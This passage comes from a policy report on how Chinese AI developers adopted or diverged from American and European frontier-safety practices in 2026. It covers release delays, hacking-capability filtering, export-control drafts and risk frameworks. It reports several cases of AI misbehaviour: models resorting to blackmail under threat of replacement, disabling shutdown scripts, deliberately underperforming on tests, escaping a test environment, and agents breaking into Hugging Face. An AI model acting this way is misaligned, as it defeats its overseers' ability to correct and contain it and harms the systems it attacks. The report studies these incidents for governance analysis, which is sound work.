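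The Shanghai researchers also adapted what they borrowed and added to it. They use Cybench, a set of hacking exercises that CAISI has also used, and they justify updating their report partly with data on how fast AI agents are improving from METR, an American research organisation. But they built their own hacking test, PACEbench, because they found existing ones too easy or artificial, and extended it to 32 simulated environments. In an earlier round, none of the seven models they tested could get past real defences such as a web firewall.

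Concordia AI's assessment is the best evidence that American methods have reached a Chinese developer's own models. One of its tests, Agentic-Misalignment, has American origins and shares its name with an experiment that Anthropic published in 2025, in which models under threat of replacement sometimes resorted to blackmail. DeepSeek paid for the assessment and allowed others to publish the results. Tencent also hired Fangcun and Alice, an Israeli-American start-up, to review Hy4, and Z.ai worked with Concordia AI, according to Metro Libre's *DeepSeek encarga a una consultora externa una evaluación*. Europe is another possible source of these methods. In 2026 the European AI Office chose Concordia AI as one of 20 organisations for a workshop on what outside evaluators should have to prove.

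Adopting American tests does not necessarily make a company's models safer, because the company can measure a problem without fixing it. But V4 Pro did improve in the same year that DeepSeek began paying for such measurements, and developers in both countries now have a common way to describe what is wrong with their models. The two governments may also share methods for evaluating advanced models. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said before the November 2026 APEC summit in Shenzhen that they would, though neither government mentioned those talks in its statement afterwards.

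## Checking how Chinese developers release powerful models

A company that normally releases its models' weights can lose users to rivals if it delays, weakens or withholds a model. Caution is therefore harder to fake in release decisions than in a signature or a policy document. Between August and November 2026, four Chinese developers delayed, weakened or withheld powerful models. American companies had begun restricting theirs that spring.

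### The American precedent

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, a model that could find and exploit software flaws on its own. Shen (2026) reports in the South China Morning Post that Anthropic gave access only to selected American organisations, amid warnings that the model could also make biological weapons easier to develop. Those organisations use Mythos Preview for defensive security work.

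OpenAI also makes organisations register before they can use its models best at exploiting software flaws, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. The public version of GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI launched in September, refuses advanced hacking requests. Both companies keep the weights of these models private, so they can widen or narrow access at any time.

On 12 June the US Commerce Department added export controls that blocked foreigners from using Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable, as RANE's *Beijing Explores Potential Export Restrictions on Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes. By midsummer, Chinese companies and officials could therefore see that an American company was choosing its customers for safety reasons and that the US government was keeping a powerful model from foreigners.

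### What the Chinese developers held back

| Model | Announced | What the developer held back | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 (Z.ai) | 14 August 2026 | The weights, for about two weeks | Skill at finding and exploiting software flaws |
| GLM-5.3-Flash (Z.ai) | August 2026 | Nothing | None needed |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (Moonshot) | Late October 2026 | Some hacking ability | To avoid extending the frontier of hacking ability with open weights |
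| Hy4 (Tencent) | Early November 2026 | Some hacking ability | A general warning from its chief AI scientist |
| Newest flagship Qwen (Alibaba) | By mid-November 2026 | The weights, and some hacking ability | None reported |

Z.ai said it would hold back GLM-5.3's weights while it tested the model and strengthened its controls, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*. My Big Plunge's *China’s Z.ai Drops GLM-5.3 And Its Cybersecurity Gains Are Raising Eyebrows* reports that Z.ai trained the model to find flaws, but the model's hacking skills improved faster than the company expected. In Z.ai's own tests on ExploitBench, a Carnegie Mellon benchmark, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4 percent. Its predecessor scored 24.4 percent and Anthropic's Mythos 5 scored 78 percent.

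According to ChinaTechNews' *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026), a Concordia AI researcher said that, to the best of their knowledge, no Chinese laboratory had previously publicly cited safety as its reason for delaying open weights. Z.ai has worked with Concordia AI, so the researcher was not a neutral source, but one earlier case would refute the claim.

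Despite the delay, paying customers could use GLM-5.3 from the first day through Z.ai's coding subscriptions and programming interface. Z.ai also gave selected security partners access in controlled environments, presumably with fewer filters. It had added systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, and had trained the model to reject malicious tasks. Of these safeguards, only the training carries over to the downloaded weights, and it did not make GLM-5.3 refuse any of the security firm Irregular's offensive tasks. Z.ai acknowledged that it could not control what people did with the model after release.

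Z.ai published the flagship's weights before the end of August, as planned. It did not delay GLM-5.3-Flash, which has 320 billion parameters compared with the flagship's 753 billion. People had already been using Flash under the name Ox Alpha, and Z.ai released Flash's weights when it confirmed the model's identity.

Moonshot removed hacking-related data from the text and practice tasks it used to train Kimi K3.1 Pro, but kept general coding skills. As usual, it planned to publish the weights, this time by 4 November, according to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*. On Moonshot's internal benchmark, the model succeeded at 81 percent of hacking tasks, compared with 90.5 percent for a version without these changes. The filtered version therefore failed twice as often, but it still beat its predecessor. Nobody outside the company had verified the figures.

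Much less is public about the other two, Tencent and Alibaba. Ding and Anderson report that Tencent cut hacking functions from Hy4 before releasing it. Yao Shunyu, Tencent's chief AI scientist, said in Hong Kong the same month that models' hacking ability, and soon their biological ability, would become strong enough to do real harm. Alibaba reduced the offensive ability of its newest flagship Qwen and also withheld the weights, so nobody can download the full version.

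### The export-control draft of October 2026

On 16 October 2026, China's Ministry of Commerce and Ministry of Science and Technology published Announcement 48, a draft revision of the country's catalogue of technologies whose export is banned or requires a licence. It would add 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI. The law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal counts six bans and 17 licence requirements among the AI technologies (*技术出口目录修订（上篇）*, 2026).

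One proposed ban covers AI that writes malicious code and adapts it to avoid detection, if it meets certain performance thresholds and can attack critical infrastructure, defence or core government systems. Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) describes other proposed bans on models trained on "core data", China's most sensitive legal category of data, and on high-performance AI agents used in highly sensitive settings. AI tools that help people find software flaws would need a licence if they meet the draft's criteria.

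The licence requirement for large models matters most for open release. It would cover the weights, source code and other core technology of any model that was trained with at least 10²⁶ computing operations, has at least two trillion parameters, or ranks in the global top ten on a public measure. ChinaTalk (2026) counts four Chinese models since mid-2024 with two trillion parameters, among them Kimi K3 and Qwen 3.8 Max. No released Chinese model is known to have reached the computing threshold, and the largest training runs used about a fifth of it.

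A model could also need a licence because it ranks in the top ten for safety, one of the listed measures. This suggests that the rule isn't designed mainly to hold back dangerous models.

Companies that publish a restricted model's weights would get an automatic licence. The ministry promised journalists that these exports could go ahead practically as soon as a company files (ITHome, *商务部回应《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》拟增列人工智能等技术*, 2026). Technology already in the public domain and access through an app or a programming interface would be exempt. Colville points out that China has no established procedure for automatic technology export licences. For imported goods, automatic licences usually take ten working days. He expects the government to monitor open releases more than obstruct them, but the ministries could later use the same procedure to delay or block one.

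Part of the announcement took effect immediately. Until the final catalogue comes into force, companies must register before they transfer a listed technology abroad, license it for use there or pass control of it to a foreign owner. The requirement also applies to transfers already under way. ChinaTalk describes a registration form that covers the recipient, the technology, its end use and its secrecy grade. Its account mentions no safety tests.

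DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and completed open releases and overseas licensing by 22 October, according to one of the state broadcaster's social media accounts, cited in ITHome's *DeepSeek、MiniMax 已顺利履行登记手续，完成开源和海外授权使用*. Registration therefore delayed neither company by more than six days.

Comments on the draft closed on 15 November. On 3 December, the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer still described the revision as a proposal in *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026). Therefore, no Chinese developer was subject to the proposed bans or licence rules when it made the release decisions described here.

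### Where the draft itself came from

The 10²⁶ figure is arbitrary enough to suggest copying. California's SB 53 uses it, and so did a rule on AI model exports that Washington issued in January 2025 and rescinded that May. According to ChinaTalk, the Chinese ministry said it had referred to international practice when drafting the list. No model released by a Chinese company had met the threshold, so drafters working only from those models would have had little reason to choose it.

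But the drafters seem to have borrowed a tool for controlling technology. ChinaTalk groups the rules on frontier models with those that mainly protect intellectual property, and puts only the rules on hacking, training data and minority languages firmly under state security. *China's AI export order is a switch, not a wall*, an article in The Indian Express, argues that Beijing wants leverage. It points out that the list includes chip design and large computing clusters, which pose no misuse risk, and that the rules let foreigners use Chinese models as a service but restrict transfers that would make those users independent.

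Beijing has used the catalogue in response to Washington before. In 2020 it added algorithms after the first Trump administration threatened to ban TikTok, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026). In 2026, news broke that Chinese officials were discussing controls on AI models less than four weeks after the American restriction on Mythos. The American example probably shaped the draft, but as a move in a trade and technology rivalry, so advocates of safety frameworks can claim little credit for it.

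The proposed bans on hacking tools have a clearer safety purpose. The ministry cites the danger of non-state actors or malicious entities obtaining such tools, and the same concern could apply to a general model that hacks well. However, it is unclear when such a model would count as banned technology. If it only needed a licence, its developer could get one automatically by publishing the weights, which is the hardest kind of release to reverse.

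### Why Z.ai delayed GLM-5.3

GLM-5.3 came two months before the draft, but Z.ai already knew that officials were considering restrictions. In early July, Reuters reported that the Commerce Ministry had called in Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limiting overseas access to their best models. The options went as far as barring public release, according to CNAS (2026), a US think tank. A short voluntary delay might have helped Z.ai persuade officials that companies could manage the risk themselves.

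Beijing did not stop other releases that summer, though. Tech Policy Press' *Will China Crack Down on Open Weight Models* concludes from the open distribution of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 that officials did not see these models as an unacceptable risk. Past delays caused by the Chinese state have also been longer. Matt Sheehan recalls in ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* that companies delayed releases for three to six months in 2023 while regulators wrote rules for generative AI and worked through the first approvals. By comparison, a two-week delay looks more like a company's own choice.

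Z.ai's test results best explain why it delayed GLM-5.3 and not Flash. The model's ExploitBench score had more than doubled, and Z.ai named hacking ability as the reason for the delay. The results don't explain why Z.ai thought a public warning and early access for security partners were the right response. Anthropic had set a prominent example of both four months earlier. Z.ai also used an American benchmark and presented GLM-5.3 as a rival to Anthropic's model.

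Z.ai also had something to gain from the warning. A co-founder had told Elon Musk on X that China would have a model on par with Mythos by the end of the year. When Z.ai called GLM-5.3 too capable to release without further testing, it was also advertising that it had nearly kept that promise. This is what one would expect from emulation, and Z.ai lost little by waiting, since it could sell access while the weights were unavailable. The American example probably influenced the form of the delay, while Z.ai's own results prompted it. Without Mythos, Z.ai might still have tested the model with security firms, but it would have been less likely to delay the weights and announce the delay.

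### Why the autumn models were weaker at hacking

Ding and Anderson describe the autumn releases as following the government's draft proposal. That is the right order of events, but it probably gives the wrong impression of why Moonshot acted. Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro only about a week after the draft appeared. By then it had already removed data from two stages of training, trained the model and built an unfiltered version for comparison, and it is very unlikely to have done all this in a week. If officials prompted the decision to remove the data, they did so earlier. The ministry says it consulted major companies before publishing the draft, but reports of the July meetings do not name Moonshot.

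Foreign reactions to Kimi K3 are at least as plausible a cause. In the joint British and American tests in July, K3 attempted all kinds of offensive work. Ding and Anderson report that it also broke out of a UK AI Security Institute test environment, though it did not try to break into other companies' sites. The consultancy Trivium China said US policymakers were very worried after the release. It expected Washington to restrict Chinese models more. By August, the Trump administration seemed to be considering ways to regulate open models. A developer that wanted foreign users had a reason to make its next model less alarming, even if it did not admire American safety practice. This would be American influence through market access, which does not depend on whether US companies follow their own safety rules.

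Moonshot's method also differed from that of US companies. Anthropic restricted who could use Mythos, whereas Moonshot changed what its own model could do, because it planned to let anyone download it. Moonshot said it aimed to avoid releasing open weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". Like DeepSeek's tiers, this standard depends on what other developers have already built, and American companies build most of the strongest models.

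The draft could have mattered more for Tencent. Hy4 appeared about three weeks after it, and a company can train a finished model to refuse tasks, or remove some of its skills, faster than it can filter the original training data. People may also have brought ideas from the US, since Yao worked at OpenAI before he joined Tencent. Tencent's Xuanwu Lab was also one of the security teams that worked with Z.ai on GLM-5.3, according to ChinaTechNews' *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3* (2026). However, Yao's warning was about what models would soon be able to do, and it did not point to a particular American rule. Tencent probably had several reasons, and the evidence does not show which was decisive.

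The Qwen decision is weak evidence of a safety practice, because Alibaba reportedly gave no safety reason for withholding the weights and has an obvious commercial one. Customers who cannot download a model have to pay Alibaba to run it. The draft adds another incentive, because selling access to a model would need no export licence, while sending its weights abroad might. Alibaba had also attended the July meetings. Reducing Qwen's hacking ability fits a safety motive better, but Alibaba's filters already apply to customers who use Qwen on its servers. If safety were the main reason for withholding the weights, one would expect Alibaba to publish hacking results for the full version and explain what would have to change before it released the weights.

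### Two weeks or a lasting restriction

A short delay reduces risk only if someone uses the time well. Suppose, for illustration, that a newly released model would help attackers break into ten more organisations a month for a year, until better defences stopped them. Delaying the release by two weeks would prevent about five of the 120 break-ins if defenders still finished on the same date. If they started improving their defences only when the weights came out, the delay would prevent none. Keeping the weights private would prevent all 120, unless another developer published a comparable model. If that happened after four months, keeping them private would prevent 40.

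Z.ai did try to help defenders. With Chinese universities and security firms, it found 2,436 flaws in 269 software projects, more than 1,000 of them of medium to high severity. But only 53 of the findings were public by the time of the announcement. The rest were under embargo while Z.ai notified the affected projects, and two weeks is little time to fix so many flaws and get users to install the fixes. Attackers who downloaded the model could use it to look for some of the same flaws.

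The delay could also have let Z.ai cancel the release if testers found something unacceptable, which is potentially the delay's greatest benefit. But Z.ai announced an approximate release date along with the tests, and it did not say what result would make it withhold the weights. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the tests could have changed the decision.

*Beyond the Binary* (2026) argues that, because nobody can recall published weights, developers should release a model's weights only when there is credible evidence that they can reduce its risks effectively. In October 2026 the security company CrowdStrike said that hackers had already used DeepSeek's model in attacks on organisations in 14 countries.

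A lasting restriction protects more people for longer, but it keeps the model from defenders who are not on the approved list. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face that summer, Hugging Face tried to investigate with American models, but their guardrails blocked the requests, so it used GLM-5.2 instead. A restriction also stops protecting people once somebody publishes a similar model. Anthropic limited access to Mythos in April, and by the end of August anyone could download GLM-5.3, which in Anthropic's own tests produced working attacks nearly as often as Mythos.

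Moonshot's filtering still works after people download the model, but retraining could bring back some of the hacking skills. Xiaojian Li, the founder of Fangcun AI, calls this kind of filtering a good balance of cost and effect but "not perfect". The filtered model scored 81 percent on Moonshot's own benchmark, so it would still be better at hacking than any other model the company had planned to give away.

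## Weighing the other explanations

The Chinese release decisions of 2026 and DeepSeek's risk policy came after similar American steps. But they also came after Xi Jinping warned that AI could escape control, European regulators gained the power to fine AI developers, and AI agents broke into real computer systems. If any of these would have been enough to change Chinese practice, copying explains little of the change, even where the practices look American.

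### Orders and signals from Beijing

Since 2023, companies in China have had to assess and register generative AI services before offering them to the public. The assessments focus mainly on political content. CoinCentral's *DeepSeek Calls for Greater Transparency in China's Growing AI Oversight* describes a filing system that is growing quickly but remains opaque to developers, and mentions exemptions for open-source AI. Registration can explain why a Chinese company has compliance staff and a testing routine. The requirement had been in force for three years when Z.ai delayed GLM-5.3, so it cannot explain why hacking became a reason for delay that August.

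Officials set out their views on more extreme risks in the AI Safety Governance Framework. TC260, the standards committee under the internet regulator, has published a new version every September since 2024. The first, *AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0*, sorted risks into those inherent in the technology, those from its use, and its indirect effects on society. It recommended secure software development, better data, evaluation and monitoring, all in general terms. It was also the first such Chinese framework to include an explicit loss-of-control scenario. According to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), TC260 could not rule out that future AI might acquire resources, copy itself and seek power.

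Version 2.0, from September 2025, was more practical. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* counts more than 30 measures, arranged by stage from development to use. For example, developers should be able to roll a model back to an earlier version, and operators should keep logs. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, point to two measures against catastrophic risks. Developers should keep sensitive data on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and missiles out of training, and AI systems should have "circuit breakers" for extreme situations. Moonshot later kept data out of training to guard against hacking, which this measure did not cover. TC260's only recommendation on open-weight models was to assess more carefully how their flaws spread.

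TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), released on 14 September, warns that AI already shows signs of improving itself at an accelerating rate. It also covers AI agents in much more detail than before. OhmyNews' *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고* (roughly, "China's chilling AI risk warning") describes an appendix under which each agent should have its own identity and as few permissions as possible. A person should approve its riskiest actions, and the operator should revoke its credentials when the agent is retired.

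Versions 1.0 and 2.0 created no legal duties. Sheehan and Singer compare version 2.0 with the voluntary risk framework from NIST, the US standards agency, but expect China to turn its guidance into binding standards much faster. Four months after version 1.0, TC260 had drafted a plan for the technical standards to implement it. Ten days after version 2.0, it invited organisations to help write a standard for grading risks. China has also begun drafting a mandatory standard for agent safety, according to The Standard's version of a Reuters report. Guidelines from May 2026 already require developers to improve their ability to detect, block and recover from improper behaviour by agents. A company that reads these documents has reason to expect binding rules and may act early to influence them.

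### Where the official risk list comes from

The framework's three-part structure and many of its entries appear to be Chinese. OhmyNews lists several entries that American documents lack, including threats to ideological security, cognitive warfare and damage to cultural diversity. TC260 also counts foreign export controls as a safety risk, because they can cut off supplies of chips and software.

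The entries on catastrophic risk more closely resemble foreign thinking. Chinese and foreign scientists had agreed on a red line against unauthorised self-copying six months before version 1.0 included such a scenario. That makes borrowing plausible, but TC260 had already raised the possibility of algorithmic self-improvement in a 2019 white paper, before any American company had a frontier safety framework.

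Version 3.0 draws some of its evidence from industry reports of models that disabled shutdown scripts, deliberately did badly in tests, or broke out of a test environment into real outside systems. The last description fits OpenAI's agents, which broke into Hugging Face in July. The drafters were learning from foreign incidents, which is different from adopting foreign rules. Most of the remedies, such as agent identities and graded risks, are part of a system that TC260 was already building.

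Version 3.0 should also not be read as a response to the American warnings of that month. Anthropic's chief executive had called for slower AI development days earlier, but the framework always comes out during China's cybersecurity week in September, and TC260 had organised 26 institutions to write it. Officials were openly hostile to the American calls. CNA's version of the report quotes a China Daily editorial, published on the day of the release, that called them a "coordinated play" to preserve US dominance. A day later, when asked about the warnings, a foreign ministry spokesman cited the new framework as part of China's own efforts, according to ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings* (2026). Officials this hostile are unlikely to acknowledge that an idea came from the US, even if it did.

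### Xi's speech

At the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026, Xi called for measures "to forestall loss of control", according to MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a memo from an American research institute. Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies says in DigiChina's *Forum* that this was his first known mention of the risk in connection with AI specifically. In January he had used the phrase about future technologies in general.

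The speech placed no direct duty on developers. Xi called for "laws and regulations, technological monitoring, early warning and emergency response systems", which are jobs for officials. Kendra Schaefer of Trivium China expected the speech to lead to more testing before release and stricter rules on what companies may release. Arcesati was more cautious, and could not tell whether China's leaders were worried about the same technical failures as foreign safety researchers or about people losing judgement and power to machines more generally.

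Two months later, TC260 listed the same four systems in the same order in version 3.0 and, like Xi, followed them with the line on security, misuse and human control. This match is much closer than any between the Chinese commitments and the Seoul text. But TC260 had already made preventing loss of control a principle in September 2025, ten months before the speech. Technical bodies seem to have passed the idea up to the leadership, which sent it back down with more authority.

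How far it then reached companies is less clear. They acted over several months and used different methods: Z.ai delayed releasing its weights, Moonshot filtered its data, Alibaba kept its weights private and DeepSeek wrote a policy. If they had been following an order, they would probably have acted at about the same time and in the same way. Z.ai also acted a month before version 3.0. Official concern probably made caution safer and more attractive for companies without requiring specific measures.

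The domestic influence on DeepSeek's committee is clearer. Its full name is the AI science and technology ethics committee, and China's ethics review rules, in force since December 2023, require organisations that do ethically sensitive AI research to set up a science and technology ethics committee of at least seven people with a chair. DeepSeek's committee has the same minimum size, a number DeepSeek would not have got from any American framework. DeepSeek seems to have taken a kind of committee that Chinese rules already required and given it a new job, approving the release of weights.

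### European law

The rest of DeepSeek's policy looks more European. ITHome reports that DeepSeek notes the dangers it covers are called both "systemic risks" and "frontier risks", then uses only the first term. "Systemic risk" is the legal term in the EU's AI Act. California's law refers to "catastrophic risk", and American companies mostly write about frontier or catastrophic risks.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary guide to complying with the AI Act. Its safety chapter applies only to models with systemic risk. An appendix names four risks that developers of these models must always assess, and they are almost the same as DeepSeek's.

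| | DeepSeek's policy | EU code |
|---|---|---|
| Name for the dangers | Systemic risks | Systemic risks |
| Dangers covered | Cyberattacks; chemical and biological harm; harmful manipulation; loss of control | Cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm; harmful manipulation; loss of control |
| Decisions covered | Release | Development, release and use |
| Who is responsible | An ethics committee | People assigned to oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance |
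| Role of existing open-weight models | They help decide how strictly DeepSeek reviews a release | A model weaker than one of them is exempt from the security duties |

Harmful manipulation is the most informative entry because it is a more unusual choice than hacking or biological weapons, which anyone worried about powerful AI would probably list. OpenAI's original 2023 framework covered persuasion, but the company dropped it as a tracked category in April 2025. Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation that September, in the version of its framework introduced in *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025). AiNews' *DeepMind Expands Frontier Safety Framework With New AI Risk Domains* describes a threshold for models that could change beliefs and behaviour on a large scale. DeepSeek could have taken the category from Google, but the code had included it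 two months earlier, alongside the same three other risks and under the name "systemic risk".

DeepSeek's habit of comparing its models with open-weight ones also has a European precedent. The safety chapter of the EU code exempts models weaker than open-weight ones from some protections against weight theft. The METR-hosted policy with the same exemption is METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template for other companies that draws primarily on this chapter. DeepSeek greatly extended the idea by using the comparison to decide which models to release openly.

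### What Brussels can demand of Chinese developers

European law would be a stronger explanation if Chinese companies had signed the code, but none was on the list of signatories that the European Commission published in August 2025. Mondaq's *The AI Act Code Of Practice* explains that following the code helps a developer meet its legal duties but does not guarantee that it has met them. Signing is optional, but a developer that does not sign must still comply with the Act and show this in some other way.

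Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can demand documents, test a model, and order a company to restrict or withdraw it. It can also fine a company up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers of models that were on the European market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, but DeepSeek's V4 and its successors are too new to qualify.

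The Act also covers more Chinese models than American laws do. It presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The largest known Chinese training runs used about twice the Act's threshold. Publishing a model's weights does not exempt it, because the Act's exemptions for open-source models do not apply to models with systemic risk.

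The timing fits too, since DeepSeek published its policy four months after enforcement began. But Alibaba, with its international cloud business, probably has more to lose in Europe than DeepSeek does, and it had no published framework when the Future of Life Institute last checked in June.

DeepSeek's policy also falls short of the code. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025) lists what the code requires, including a decision on whether to go ahead with development and use as well as release. DG CNECT's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a report from the Commission department responsible for AI, sets out four separate responsibilities. One is assurance, which in risk management means an independent check that the other responsibilities are being met. DeepSeek has reported no such check on its committee. It seems to have borrowed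 the European list of risks without trying to comply with the code.

DeepSeek may have picked up the European list of dangers and its terms from Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy it was already paying. Concordia, which the European AI Office had invited to a workshop that year, called its study of V4 Pro a "systemic risk assessment" and covered the same dangers.

The US deserves some of the credit for the code. The EU AI Office's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* says that industry best practice and the experience of AI developers informed it, and most of the published frameworks its drafters could consult came from American companies. The texts have since become harder to separate, and a later version of METR's example, METR (2025), adds passages derived from California's SB 53. But the American contribution to the code was mostly complete by July 2025. A new American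 measure would reach DeepSeek by this route only if European officials also adopted it.

### A shock felt in both countries

By the summer of 2026, models in both countries could do things that alarmed their developers. GLM-5.3's hacking skills, the Hugging Face break-in and Kimi K3's escape from a British test environment came to light in July and August. The Standard reports that on 1 September Wang Lihong, a senior official at China's internet regulator, called for particular vigilance over models that escape their test environments and attack real systems.

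A shared shock should lead companies to act only against the danger that alarmed them. The release decisions fit this well, because all four companies either cited their model's hacking ability or reduced it.

None of the four gave biological risk as its reason for holding a model back, though American companies had worried about it for longer. By December 2025, Transformer noted, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had all warned that their models might soon help novices develop biological weapons. A company copying American caution as a whole would probably have copied this concern too.

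Eric Xu, a rotating chairman of Huawei, gave a blunter version of the same explanation. According to *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (2026), an opinion column in The Korea Times, he wondered whether Chinese AI was advanced enough to face the risks that American companies were debating. He suggested that Chinese developers might have to speed up before they could "also feel the risks". In DigiChina's forum, Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group says officials likewise treated the safety of the underlying models as a distant concern while Chinese models lagged. She adds that they now also want to look like credible global leaders, a motive closer to emulation.

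Chinese policy has changed before with the country's view of its own AI abilities. The Carnegie Endowment's *China's AI Policy in the DeepSeek Era* (2025) describes how leaders put economic stimulus first after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, when China seemed to be behind. After DeepSeek's R1 succeeded in early 2025, they became more confident and promised to improve the country's AI laws.

The shock was only partly shared, though, because many of the incidents happened in American laboratories. Because foreign researchers had published their results, Chinese officials could cite models that resisted shutdown. If American companies and researchers had kept these failures secret, Chinese developers would have had to discover the problem themselves, which probably would not have taken long. Concordia AI and Fangcun both found that DeepSeek's models disabled shutdown programs, and DeepSeek's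 founder, Liang Wenfeng, co-wrote a paper warning that the behaviour of agents can be "untrustworthy". American openness may have sped up the Chinese response by some months.

American practice may also have shaped the Chinese response. In Global Times' *Chinese AI firm Fangcun urges greater attention to AI safety*, Fangcun's chief executive, Li Xiaojian, argued for independent testing and pointed out that OpenAI and Anthropic already work with outside evaluators. Li sells such tests, so he had a reason to choose prominent examples. But he evidently expected Chinese readers to find the American companies persuasive, even in a newspaper that had just attacked Anthropic.

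The shock explains DeepSeek's policy less well. A company alarmed by hacking would have little reason to add manipulation to its list, and Concordia AI had rated V4 Pro below the best open-weight model in every area it tested. DeepSeek was preparing for models it had not yet released.

### When American promises weakened

In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise of a unilateral pause. US federal policy on frontier safety remained voluntary. If Chinese developers were copying the US, one would expect them to lose interest in frontier safety or weaken their own rules. Instead, the main events of the year showed growing interest or stronger rules.

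| 2026 | United States | Chinese and European authorities | Chinese developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | Anthropic drops its pause promise | CAICT adds loss of control to its tests | |
| April | Anthropic restricts Mythos; Google DeepMind revises its framework | | DeepSeek releases V4 with open weights |
| May | | China issues guidelines on AI agents | |
| July | OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face | Xi warns of loss of control | Moonshot announces Kimi K3 |
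| August | | EU enforcement begins | Z.ai delays GLM-5.3's weights |
| September | OpenAI launches Astra, which refuses advanced hacking requests | TC260 publishes version 3.0 | |
| October | | China proposes export controls | Moonshot reduces its model's hacking ability |
| November | | | Tencent and Alibaba do the same |
| December | | | DeepSeek publishes its policy |

This is evidence against the simplest form of copying, in which Chinese practice becomes stricter or looser along with American practice as a whole. It is weaker evidence against the copying of specific practices, because American companies did not loosen all of theirs. They weakened a promise about development in February but began restricting access to their best hacking models in April. Chinese developers' release decisions followed the second change.

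Other American rules also became stricter, including the state laws in California and New York. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a review of the company's April revision, finds that the changes improved the framework overall and raised a security standard, though the new governance section was thin. Google DeepMind issued press releases for earlier versions of the framework but not for this one. A Chinese company that followed American practice through the news could easily have heard about Anthropic's retreat and missed Google DeepMind's improvement.

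The test also lacks a suitable subject, because no Chinese developer is known to have promised to pause, so none could withdraw the promise after Anthropic did. Any effect could appear only in what Chinese companies wrote afterwards. DeepSeek's policy reportedly restricts only release, as it would if the company had copied the weaker American standard of 2026. But the Chinese commitments of December 2024 already left out any duty to stop, while Anthropic's promise was still in force, so DeepSeek did not need Anthropic's example to do the same.

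A better test would come if OpenAI gave everyone access to its best hacking tools while models remained as dangerous as before, because Moonshot would then have to decide whether to keep filtering its training data.

### Putting odds on the explanations

Readers can use odds to combine these pieces of evidence without treating any one as decisive. **All the figures here are invented** to show how the evidence fits together, and readers can replace them with their own.

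This estimate assumes that the main cause of a Chinese practice was either the American example or one of its three rivals. If all four start out equally likely, the odds for the American example are 1 to 3, or a 25 percent chance. Each piece of evidence then multiplies those odds by a factor, which is how likely the evidence is if the American example was the main cause, relative to how likely it is if a rival was. A factor of 3 means three times as likely, and 1/2 means half as likely.

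| | Words: the commitments of December 2024 | Procedures: DeepSeek's policy | Conduct: the releases of August to November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting odds | 1 to 3 | 1 to 3 | 1 to 3 |
| Evidence for the American example | × 8: same subjects in the same order as the White House list and the Seoul text | × 3: written tiers and release conditions, a form that American companies developed | × 3: American companies restricted similar models a few months earlier |
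| Evidence for a rival | × 1/2: one text for seventeen companies, from an alliance close to a ministry | × 1/3: European name and list of risks; × 1/2: committee that fits Chinese ethics rules | × 1/2: restrictions concern only hacking; × 2/3: officials discussed limits with companies in July |
| Withdrawal test | Does not apply | × 1 | × 1 |
| Final odds | 4 to 3 | 1 to 6 | 1 to 3 |
| Chance that the American example was the main cause | 57 percent | 14 percent | 25 percent |

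The withdrawal test has a factor of 1 because the events of 2026 were about equally likely under either explanation. A reader who thinks Anthropic's retreat sent a stronger signal than the new restrictions would use a smaller factor.

The estimate is highest for the wording because the order of the promises is arbitrary, and the other explanations do not account for it well. This estimate covers only the text, not why the alliance wanted one.

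For DeepSeek's policy, the estimate depends most on how one treats the EU code. The factor of 1/3 counts European wording as evidence against American influence. Someone who considers the code largely a European edition of American frameworks could replace that factor with 1, which would raise the chance of American influence from 14 to 33 percent. The committee matters less, because a company could copy the idea of a framework from the US and still assign the work to an existing body.

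The estimate for conduct is the least secure because it combines four companies that probably had different reasons for what they did. Z.ai's delay looks more like Anthropic's handling of Mythos than Moonshot's filtering does. If that resemblance were ten times as likely with American influence as without it, rather than three times, the chance that American influence explains Z.ai's delay would be 53 percent.

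Multiplying the factors also assumes that each piece of evidence adds something new, which is doubtful in the conduct column. American models became good at hacking first, so the American restrictions would have come first whether or not anybody in China was paying attention to them. A factor of 3 for that sequence may therefore be too high.

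## What earlier Chinese borrowing of foreign rules shows

The odds above are calculated from a starting assumption that four explanations are equally likely. China's record with borrowed foreign rules in other fields gives a less arbitrary starting point. Personal data, vehicle exhaust and nuclear power are the three cases with enough evidence to compare.

### Data protection

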